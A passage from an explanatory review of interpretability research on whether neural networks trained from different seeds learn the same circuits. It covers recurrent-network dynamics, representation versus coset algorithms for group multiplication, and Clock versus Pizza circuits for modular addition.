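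To compare dynamics, they fitted a matrix A to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones, and found the rotation C that brings two such matrices closest together. To compare weights, they looked for the renumbering P of the hidden units that does the same for the recurrent weights:

dynamical distance = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

weight distance = min over P of ‖W₁ − Pᵀ W₂ P‖

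They also measured how much the networks' errors varied on sequences or delays twice as long as those in training. The table shows how each change in the training setup affected the similarity between networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
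| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complex or dense weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The researchers made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. As tasks got harder, the networks' dynamics became more similar, which supports the first of Huh and colleagues' reasons for convergence, that more demands leave fewer suitable solutions. But the networks' weights became less similar. The dynamics never became identical, though. Distances between networks were on average about ten times as large as distances between two samples of activity from the same network.

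Huang and colleagues explain the result for weights through feature learning, the degree to which training changes a network's internal features from the random ones it started with. Harder tasks moved the weights further from their starting values, and runs that move further from different starting points can end up further apart. When the researchers increased feature learning directly on the same task, the dynamics again became more alike and the weights less alike. However, part of the increase in distance between the weights may just reflect larger weights, because the measure does not correct for their size, and doubling all the weights in both networks would double the distance.

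A small example shows how dynamics can agree when weights do not. Leave out the inputs and the tanh, and suppose that two networks with two hidden units each have these recurrent weights:

W₁ = [0.9, 0; 0, 0.1]

W₂ = [0.5, 0.4; 0.4, 0.5]

In the first network, one unit keeps 90% of its value at each step and the other keeps 10%. In the second, the state (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0.9) and the state (1, −1) becomes (0.1, −0.1). Both networks have one memory that fades slowly and one that fades quickly, at the same rates, but the second network spreads each memory over both units. A rotation of 45 degrees turns one matrix into the other, so the dynamical distance is 0. The weight distance is 0.8 whichever way we number the units.

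Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the same networks. A researcher who wants to know how a network stores information over time would call these two alike, while one who wants to reuse an explanation of a particular unit would call them different. Even comparisons of activations can give different results. When Huang and colleagues compared the networks' states without regard to their order in time, harder tasks did not consistently make them more alike. Researchers who claim that runs converge or diverge thus have to specify the level at which the claim applies.

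### Whether the differences are only a matter of coordinates

Supporters of convergence can reply that two networks with different weights may be the same network in other coordinates. Most of these studies had already allowed for this to some extent:

| What the researchers compared | Changes of coordinates that do not count as a difference |
|---|---|
| Raw weights (Kwok and colleagues; Chang and colleagues) | None |
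| Barriers after matching (Kwok and colleagues), paired neurons (Brown and colleagues), recurrent weights (Huang and colleagues) | Renumbering |
| Dynamics (Huang and colleagues) | Renumbering and rotation |
| Angle based on CKA (Kwok and colleagues) | Renumbering, rotation and overall scale |
| Spans of neurons (Wang and colleagues) | Any reversible linear change |
| Outputs (D'Amour and colleagues) | Any change that preserves the network's function |

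The reply that separate runs produce the same network in different coordinates undermines the evidence from raw weight distances. It also weakens the evidence from comparisons that allow only for renumbering, though less so, because the matching algorithms may miss the best match and part of a network may tolerate rotations. It can't explain differences in outputs. Two classifiers that differed only in coordinates would give the same answer for every image, but the ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of them. However, output differences are a poor measure of how much the interiors differ. Two networks could share most of their features and still disagree on many images because their last layers weight those features differently.

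The loss also permits more varied solutions than a set of ordinary training runs finds, so something else in training narrows the choice. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains recurrent networks one after another and penalises each for activity that is linearly predictable from the earlier networks' activity. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they held information in patterns of activity that changed over time, whereas ordinary networks held it in stable states. Some also did better on difficult inputs unlike those in training.

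The remaining differences between runs often follow a pattern. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), networks with identical training settings found qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the group of neurons behind one rhythm stayed largely independent of the others in every run, while other parts of the structure varied. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports that changing only the seed changed how models that learn addition arranged the numbers internally, but each arrangement followed one frequency from the same limited set.

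## The view that runs choose differently from one family of solutions

Chughtai and colleagues tested weak universality, the claim that runs learn solutions from one limited family, by training small networks to combine the elements of a group. Group theory provided the list of possible solutions.

### Groups and representations

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements into an element of the set. One element must leave every other unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The six ways to reorder three objects form a group called S₃. Reversing ABC gives CBA, and then swapping the first two places gives BCA. Together, these steps move the first object to the end, which is also one of the six reorderings. Swapping first and then reversing gives CAB instead, so the order of the steps matters.

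A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For three objects, matrices of zeros and ones will do:

swap the first two = [0, 1, 0; 1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1]

reverse = [0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 0; 1, 0, 0]

swap × reverse = [0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1; 1, 0, 0]

The matrix on the right of a product acts first, so the last line turns (A, B, C) into (B, C, A).

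None of these matrices changes a column of three equal numbers. Setting that fixed direction aside leaves a representation by 2×2 matrices that cannot be broken up further. A representation like this is called irreducible, and every finite group has a finite list of them. S₅, the group of the 120 reorderings of five objects, has seven. The trivial one assigns 1 to every element, so it is no use for the task. The sign representation assigns 1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The other five have dimensions 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Removing the fixed direction from the 5×5 matrices of zeros and ones leaves one of the four-dimensional ones, called the standard representation. Multiplying it by the sign representation gives the other.

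### An algorithm built on matrices

The networks received two elements, a and b, and had to name the product ab. Most had a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, and they trained on 40% of all pairs. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that they work in three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some representation ρ.
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Score every candidate answer c by a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

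score(c) = tr[ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)] = tr ρ(abc⁻¹)

With matrices of zeros and ones, the trace counts the objects that stay in place. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ changes nothing and the trace reaches its maximum. In the example above, BCA scores 3, the three reorderings that swap a single pair score 1, and ABC and CAB score 0. Some representations cannot identify the answer because they assign the same matrix to different elements. The sign representation, for instance, gives 60 of the 120 candidates in S₅ the same top score. A network can also use several representations and add their scores.

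The second step is difficult for a network, because its hidden units can only add their inputs and apply a ReLU. For two signs s and t, four units are enough:

s·t = ½ [ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s)]

Chughtai and colleagues found units of this kind. For larger matrices, they could read the entries of the product from the hidden layer's activations, but they did not work out how the layer computes them.

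The researchers examined one S₅ network in depth. Its embeddings, the vectors that stand for the inputs, used only 17 of a possible 120 directions, which were the 16 entries of the standard representation's matrices and the single entry of the sign representation. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and using only this part of the scores lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the standard representation's product from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the loss of about 4.8 from guessing at random.

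### What varied between runs

The researchers then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. They found signs of the same algorithm throughout, but the networks used different representations. The table lists these representations by dimension, in the order each network learned them. A prime marks a second representation of the same dimension. For S₅, 4 is the standard representation and 4′ is its product with the sign representation. A₅ is the group of the 60 even reorderings of five objects.

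| Group and architecture | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₅, MLP | 1, 4′, 4, 5 | 1, 4 | 1, 4, 5′ | 1, 4 |
| S₅, transformer | 1, 4′ | 1, 4′ | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| A₅, MLP | 4, 3, 3′ | 4, 3, 3′ | 3, 5, 4 | 5, 3, 4, 3′ |
| A₅, transformer | 3, 3′ | 3, 3′ | 5, 3′, 3 | 4 |

When a group has more representations, different runs can share fewer of them. Addition of the numbers 0 to 112 with wrap-around is also a group, and it has 56 two-dimensional representations, each a rotation at a different frequency. The four MLPs used 13, 11, 15 and 10 of them, and no frequency appeared in all four. The transformers had more weights but used three or four each, and one frequency appeared in more than one transformer.

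Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to tend to learn simple representations, and at first measured simplicity by dimension. In 50 further MLP runs on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most of these runs used two representations, but some used more. Networks usually learned the one-dimensional sign representation first. Dimension does not fully explain the results, because it would make the two four-dimensional representations equally likely, and the standard one was much more common. Two of the A₅ networks in the table also learned the four-dimensional representation before either three-dimensional one, and two others started with the five-dimensional one.

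They conclude that this task shows weak but not strong universality. Researchers can list every circuit a network might use, one for each representation, but the circuits a given run learns, and their order, are "arbitrary". They compare the list to a periodic table and hope that similar tables exist for real tasks. Compiling such a table requires studying many networks, since the S₅ network they studied in depth contained only two of the six useful representations.

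### An algorithm built on cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the groups of reorderings of five and six objects. They used the same setup as Chughtai and colleagues but concluded that the networks had learned a different algorithm.

Their explanation starts from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. In S₃, the two reorderings that leave the last place alone, ABC and BAC, form a subgroup. Combining each member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. If the fixed reordering is applied second, the cosets divide the six reorderings by where C ends up: {ABC, BAC}, {ACB, BCA} and {CAB, CBA}. If it is applied first, the cosets divide them by which object ends up last: {ABC, BAC}, {ACB, CAB} and {BCA, CBA}.

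Two neurons can use such cosets to test whether the product ab puts C last. The reordering b acts first and moves C to some place p. Then a moves whatever is in some place q to the end, so C ends up last only if p = q. Suppose a neuron receives these inputs:

| Place | Input from a, if q is this place | Input from b, if p is this place |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | −2 | 2 |

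The inputs cancel exactly when p = q. If b reverses the row and a swaps the first two places, then p is the first place and q is the third, so the inputs sum to −4 and C is not last. A ReLU turns −4 into 0, so the network needs a partner neuron with the opposite signs, which outputs 4. When either neuron is active, the output weights lower the scores of all answers that put C last. With five objects there are 25 such tests, one for each object and place, and together they identify the answer without multiplying any matrices.

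Almost all neurons fit this description. For each neuron, Stander and colleagues searched for the subgroup whose cosets best accounted for its inputs. In over 99.2% of neurons, the summed variance within cosets was less than the neuron's total variance, and for most of them the ratio of the two was below one in a million. Removing the remaining neurons lowered the accuracy of only two of the 128 S₅ networks, to 99% and 98%.

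Stander and colleagues argue that cosets also explain most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence. The permutations that send one particular object to the same place form a coset. Apart from a constant, any function that depends only on where that object goes consists entirely of the standard representation. A network built from such cosets would therefore have the same 16 directions in its embeddings, and its scores would correlate with the traces. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks look up or multiply matrices, except for the sign representation.

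They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, which kept the accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. The coset account predicts this, because a neuron and its partner together compute an absolute value. But the result does not rule out the matrix account, because the four-unit formula for multiplying signs is also half the difference of two absolute values, (|s + t| − |s − t|)/2.

### Reconciling the two accounts

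*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) states that the coset result refuted the claim that networks use representations to compose elements of every group. This seems too strong, because *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that the coset and representation accounts both describe real properties of the same neurons.

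Their explanation rests on sets of vectors that a representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves. The 2×2 matrices for S₃ are the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, so they move each corner to a corner. Wu and colleagues found that the input a neuron receives from an element g has the form

f(g) = uᵀ ρ(g) v

where v is one of the shuffled vectors and u is a fixed direction. In the triangle, ρ(g)v is always one of three corners, so f takes at most three values, each shared by the two elements of a coset. But f is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), so it belongs to a single representation. Wu and colleagues prove that a function has this form exactly when it has both the property that Chughtai and colleagues found and the one that Stander and colleagues found.

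The neuron in the table above has this form because 2, 0 and −2 add up to zero. If the first column were 5, 0 and −2 and the second had the opposite signs, the inputs would still cancel when p = q, but the neuron would also include the trivial representation. The coset account does not explain why this does not happen in trained networks.

In the full circuit, each pair of shuffled vectors has one neuron, or a group of neurons that acts as one. The circuit's output then depends on the inputs a and b and the candidate c only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity element exactly when c = ab. The circuit therefore treats all pairs of inputs alike, although no single step multiplies two matrices.

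To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to construct proofs about 100 S₅ networks. Their program takes a network's weights and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above every other answer. It also calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must be right on that pair. The program took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

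The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have made this version too pessimistic, so its failure is weak evidence against cosets. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe and found effects in the same direction, so the original interventions are only weak evidence for that account.

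The two teams in this dispute studied the same kind of network on the same task, and both found that runs differ, but they described the differences in different terms. Stander and colleagues found that circuits for one subgroup of ten elements use one of two five-dimensional representations, depending on the run. They regard these as the same circuit, but they would be two circuits under Chughtai and colleagues' account. Wu and colleagues label circuits by both the representation and the set of vectors, so they would also count two. Some of the reported divergence may therefore come from the explanation researchers use rather than from the networks.

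An incomplete explanation can also hide differences between networks. All 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks had the properties that the earlier teams described, but 45 departed from the full circuit. In some, the direction u varied between neurons that should have shared it, and others had no neuron for some of the pairs of vectors. The networks in which u varied had a higher loss and larger weights, and Wu and colleagues suspect that training settled on a poor solution in these networks by chance.

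### How arbitrary the choice is

The later work also suggests that the representations a run learns are less arbitrary than Chughtai and colleagues thought. A circuit needs enough neurons to cover every pair of shuffled vectors. The smallest set for the standard representation of S₅ has five vectors, so its circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The other four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues point out that ranking the representations by the size of their smallest set matches how often they appeared in the 50 runs, while ranking them by dimension does not.

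Chance still matters, and in some cases the outcome can be predicted from the starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network that squares its hidden units' inputs and trains on every pair of group elements. It proves that each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation, counting a complex representation and its conjugate as one. In groups where the order of combination does not matter, the neuron settles on the representation that was strongest in its random starting weights. Each non-trivial representation in these groups is equally likely to be learned.

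In S₅, where order does matter, the task seems to favour one solution. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated before training which sets of directions the embeddings could settle into. For S₅, the two smallest sets that can solve the task have 16 dimensions each and correspond to the group's two four-dimensional representations. All 20 runs favoured the standard representation, whichever was stronger in the starting weights. About 13% of a random embedding's squared length lies in each set, but a small increase in the other representation's share could change the outcome. When the researchers raised that share to 15%, three of ten runs favoured the other representation, and at 18% all ten did.

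Jeong and colleagues do not know why networks learn the standard representation by default. One possible reason is the number of neurons each circuit needs. The preference may also depend on the architecture, since Chughtai and colleagues' four S₅ transformers split evenly between the two representations.

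## Whether different circuits for modular addition are different algorithms

Modular addition is one of the most closely analysed tasks, but researchers disagree about whether networks solve it with one algorithm or several. The numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and wrap around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. As in the group networks, a network embeds each number as a vector, gives every candidate answer c a score called a logit, and chooses the answer with the highest logit. In 2023, researchers described two circuits for this task, the Clock and the Pizza, which seemed to reach the same answers by different methods. Others have since argued that both are versions of one algorithm. The dispute matters for weak universality because unrelated algorithms are much harder to list than variations on one algorithm.

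### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the Clock from a one-layer transformer that they trained on 30% of the pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. The network places the numbers on a circle. For a frequency k, consecutive numbers are an angle of w = 2πk/p apart, and the number a sits at the point

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa)

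On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, w is 30 degrees. The network then multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers to find the point at the sum of their angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Finally, it compares this point with the position of each candidate c:

Clock logit = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc = cos w(a + b − c)

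For 1 + 7 on the 12-hour clock, the angles add up to 30 + 210 = 240 degrees, which is the position of 8. The candidate answer 8 gets a logit of 1, its neighbour 7 gets 0.87, and 2, on the opposite side, gets −1.

The right answer's lead over the next-highest logit shrinks as the circle holds more numbers, and with 113 numbers on one circle it is only about 0.0015. The network therefore adds the logits from several circles with different frequencies. These all peak at the right answer, but their other high values fall in different places and partly cancel. Nanda and colleagues' main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and a weighted sum of five Clock logits explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of these frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

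### Averaging points

The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply because a head multiplies attention weights by vectors, and both depend on the input. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied what networks learn without this ability. In one of their transformers, they replaced the attention weights with constants, so that both numbers always count equally. Apart from a connection that skips the attention layer, later layers then receive only the sum of the two embeddings. Halving this sum gives the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

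[E(a) + E(b)] / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint's direction gives half the angle that the network needs, so the next step is to double it. Absolute values can do this approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU units make an absolute value. The result is

Pizza logit ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The name comes from how the solution divides the disc inside the circle into slices. Each candidate answer corresponds to two opposite slices, and the slice containing the midpoint determines the answer.

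With only two absolute values, the doubling is rough. At t = 22.5 degrees, for example, it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71. In a related network without attention, Zhong and colleagues found 44 hidden units at work on a single circle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they confirmed the doubling only by trying every input, and explains the layer's work as numerical integration. Suppose each unit has its own angle φ, and the next layer weights its output by cos 2φ. Averaged over all angles, the outputs give exactly the right shape:

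average over φ of |cos(t − φ)| · cos 2φ = (2/3π) · cos 2t

A few dozen units with well-spread angles come close to this average.

The weakness of the Pizza algorithm is the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. On the 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The factor is |cos(30° · (1 − 7)/2)| = |cos(−90°)| = 0, and every candidate gets a logit of zero. The same happens with 2 and 8 and with 3 and 9, so this circle gives identical logits for all three pairs, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12.

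When two numbers sit opposite each other on the first circle, as 1 and 7 do in addition modulo 12, a second circle can identify their sum. If its frequency is 2, consecutive numbers are 60 degrees apart, so 1, 7 and their midpoint all sit at 60 degrees. The opposite direction is 240 degrees, which is the position of 8 on the first circle. The network can therefore score each candidate by how far its position on the first circle points away from the second midpoint, and 8 scores highest. Zhong and colleagues found such an "accompanying pizza" for each of the three main circles in their network. By the end of training, the network hardly relied on these extra circles, which gave only 16.7% accuracy by themselves. They suspect that the circles form early to handle opposite pairs and that weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, later makes them unimportant.

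When one main circle gives a weak signal for a pair of numbers, the others can compensate. Zhong and colleagues used the numbers 0 to 58. Because 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but the factor can still fall to about 0.03. The main circles had k = 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers 26 apart, their factors are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34, so the second and third circles still favour the right answer. The network got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with the three largest.

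Similar factors appear in other networks that add their inputs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived a squared version, cos²(w(a − b)/2), for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their inputs. When every possible frequency contributes equally, the sum over frequencies has its highest peak at a + b and two false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high. The network still gets every answer right because its answer is the position of the highest peak.

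### How to tell the circuits apart

Zhong and colleagues compared their constant-attention network with an ordinary transformer, in which they found the Clock. (They call these Model A and Model B, and one passage of the paper swaps the labels.)

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
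| Accuracy with the three largest circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetry is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradient with respect to the first embedding and its gradient with respect to the second. The two gradients are equal for any function of x + y, but they usually differ for a product xy, where the slope is y with respect to x and x with respect to y. Gradient symmetry is weak evidence of what the constant-attention network learned, because its design adds the embeddings, which almost guarantees symmetric gradients.

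Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b. It is the average spread of these logits among input pairs with the same difference, divided by their spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula implies. Zhong and colleagues treat such a value as the more decisive sign of a Pizza.

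They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found that the Clock formula explains 81% of the variance even of an artificial, perfect Pizza, and vice versa. The formulas differ only by the factor |cos u|, which has a mean of 2/π and a mean square of 1/2 over all pairs, so their squared correlation is (2/π)² / (1/2) ≈ 0.81. A fit is therefore good evidence for one formula only if it explains well over 81% of the variance. The Pizza formula's 99% meets this standard, as does the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for the Clock.

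To see when networks learn each circuit, Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate α, which mixes the learned attention weights M with a table of ones, J:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

In "The Clock and the Pizza", networks with low attention rates mostly learned Pizzas, and those with high rates mostly learned Clocks. The boundary was sharp for a fixed width, and it moved to higher attention rates as the networks got wider. The paper's explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since an attention weight is a single number however wide the network is. Some networks near the boundary may combine both circuits, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. The distinction also blurs during training, since a network with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on that later faded.

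These results cover only a minority of the networks. Among transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs, 34.31% of those with one layer had circular embeddings, compared with 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. In the other networks, the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for future work. However, the test for circularity was strict. Each of the four largest components of the embeddings had to follow almost a single wave, so a network whose components each mix two waves would fail even if it used both waves in the usual way.

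### What changes with the seed

Most of the evidence for two circuits comes from changes in architecture. In the large experiments by Zhong and colleagues, each run had its own attention rate, and often its own width, as well as its own random starting weights. The boundary between Clocks and Pizzas therefore doesn't show that networks with the same architecture and data learn different circuits. Zhong and colleagues came closer to showing this when they found a Pizza "after several tries" at a width of 1,024 with ordinary attention, a setting where the trend predicted Pizzas might appear. The other tries presumably ended differently, but the paper does not report what those networks learned.

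Nanda and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They trained five networks of the same design from different seeds and found the same algorithm in all five, but with different frequencies:

| Run | Main frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) appear in two runs each, and none appears in three. This is about as much overlap as chance would produce, since we would expect about 2.8 matches between pairs of runs if each run had drawn the same number of frequencies at random from the 56 available.

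As in the simplified group networks, each neuron's random starting weights can determine which frequency it learns. He et al. prove this for addition, again with squared activations and small starting weights. In what they call a lottery, the winning frequency both starts out strong and has waves in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights that are already well aligned.

However, a lottery within each neuron does not always produce different sets of frequencies. In He and colleagues' experiments, which used the numbers 0 to 22 and 512 hidden units, the neurons together covered all 11 frequencies, so the seed could only determine which neurons carried which frequency. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use only a few frequencies, instead of all of them, when they have trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer. Transformers of the kind Nanda and colleagues studied have trainable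 embeddings, so the seed has more influence over which frequencies they use.

Neurons tend to settle on one frequency, but there are exceptions. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single ReLU neuron trained on the complete addition table without weight decay need not do so. This limits the theory more than the practical results, since useful networks have many neurons and researchers usually train them with weight decay.

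### One algorithm behind both circuits

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two ways to carry out what they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem splits one modular sum into smaller ones. On a 12-hour clock, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify the answer. For 1 + 7, the remainders on division by 3 are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. The remainders on division by 4 are 1 and 3, which add up to 0 modulo 4, so the answer is 4, 8 or 12, and only 8 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, the kind of set that Stander and colleagues found in networks that combine reorderings.

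A number's position on a circle can give such a remainder. With k = 3 on the 12-hour clock, the numbers fall on only four positions, one for each remainder on division by 4. But 59 is prime, so each of the 59 numbers has its own position on every circle, and they can't be grouped exactly in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle of a given frequency.

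Two numbers are neighbours on the circle if they differ by d, where k · d = 1 after wrapping around. For k = 17 and 59 numbers, d is 7, because 17 · 7 = 119 = 2 · 59 + 1. The numbers around 0 are therefore 45, 52, 0, 7, 14. A neuron that responds most strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52. It responds positively to every number within 14 steps of 0 around the circle, and these 29 numbers form an approximate coset.

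In the proposed algorithm, the network uses a few frequencies. For each frequency, it has neurons that respond when the answer lies in a certain approximate coset. Each neuron raises the logits of the candidate answers in its coset, and the correct answer is the one whose logit is raised at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues compare the algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a graph, which stays the same algorithm when programmers implement it with different data structures.

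They also calculate how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network draws m frequencies at random and adds up their Clock logits, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other candidate by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Here n is the number of possible answers and ln is the natural logarithm. For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, this gives

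m > (8.16 + 3.22) / 2.45 ≈ 4.65

Five frequencies are therefore enough for a margin above 0.5 with at least 90% probability. Ten times as many answers would require only seven. In experiments with Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs, the number of learned frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

The bound is sufficient but not necessary. For example, Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network relied mainly on three circles. The calculation also leaves out the Pizza factor, so it assumes that every circle contributes at full strength for every pair. The guarantee therefore does not follow directly for a Pizza network, where some circles contribute little to any given sum.

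McCracken and colleagues tested their account by replacing neurons' inputs with the waves it predicts. Across a wide range of training settings, most networks kept their accuracy. When n, the number of possible answers, was 66, which has several divisors, the networks learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others, as expected if they were learning something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The account could have failed these tests, and it rules out some solutions, such as a table of memorised answers. But it fits single-layer MLPs without trainable embeddings less well, because they learn every frequency, while the account predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n.

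Networks that share an algorithm of this kind can still use different frequencies. With 59 numbers there are 29 distinct frequencies, since k and 59 − k give the same circle in opposite directions, and there are 118,755 ways to choose five of them. Some of these choices differ only in how the numbers are labelled, because multiplying every number by a constant turns one set of frequencies into another. Treating such sets as equivalent puts them in groups of 29, which leaves 4,095 different kinds. An explanation of one run would therefore give a researcher the method used by other runs with the same algorithm, but not their frequencies. On this task, those are easy to find with a Fourier transform of the weights.

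### Comparing the shapes

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the circuits by the shapes that their activations form. The two papers come from largely the same team. They grouped the neurons in the first MLP layer by frequency and looked at each neuron's input before the ReLU, which is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

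The angles φ and ψ vary from neuron to neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the group's inputs depend on two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the summed embeddings, so the inputs form a disc, as in the Pizza. If φ and ψ are independent, the inputs depend on four quantities and form a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the circle that a pure Clock would, since a pure Clock's inputs would depend only on a + b.

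The team then examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, the group they analysed formed a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of its variance. The supposed Clock therefore also adds the embeddings before its MLP layer. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that most neurons in their network multiply waves of a and b, because they fitted the neurons' outputs after the ReLU, which can itself introduce such products.

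For a larger test, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that add the two embeddings, and MLPs that receive them side by side. They compared the designs with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ:

| What they compared | Constant and ordinary attention | Adding and side-by-side MLPs |
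|---|---|---|
| Pairs to which neurons respond most strongly | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 1.25 |
| Gradient symmetry | 0.78 | 1.35 |

By the first two measures, the transformers are much closer to each other than the MLPs are. Gradient symmetry still separates the transformers fairly well, although the distributions overlap. All the differences are statistically significant. A few neurons in the ordinary transformers also receive a wave that depends on a + b, so attention performs some of the multiplication that a Clock requires.

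The transformers with ordinary attention shared their training settings but not their seeds, and they were spread widely between the two extremes on Zhong and colleagues' measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this to the frequencies each network learned and to how far its neurons' two angles drifted apart. Changing the seed can therefore make a network more or less Clock-like, but it doesn't switch the network between two separate circuits.

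The team also used topology, which counts holes and ignores exact distances. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops around an enclosed space. They trained 100 networks for each combination of design and depth. The first layer usually formed a disc in both kinds of transformer and in the adding MLPs, and a torus in the side-by-side MLPs. Later layers moved towards a circle. The method sometimes missed small holes, and every disc the team checked by hand at the output was really a ring with a small hole.

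They conclude that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle, though not all through the same intermediate shape. Part of this agreement follows from the task. Pairs of numbers on circles form a torus, and their sums lie on a circle, so any network that starts with circular embeddings and represents the answers on a circle must compute a map of this kind. The finding that the published Clock and Pizza both pass through a disc is more informative, because they could have passed through another shape.

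### Fixing the level of description first

As with the recurrent networks, whether two networks count as using the same algorithm depends on the level of description. Researchers can test a claim that they do only if they choose that level before comparing them.

Sager and colleagues separated a network's algorithm, the method it uses to compute the answer, from its circuit, the way that method is spread over neurons. They counted two networks as having the same algorithm if both represent the numbers as waves at a few frequencies and add the angles. They then checked which frequencies the inputs used, how well waves fitted the logits, and whether the results agreed across seeds and training methods.

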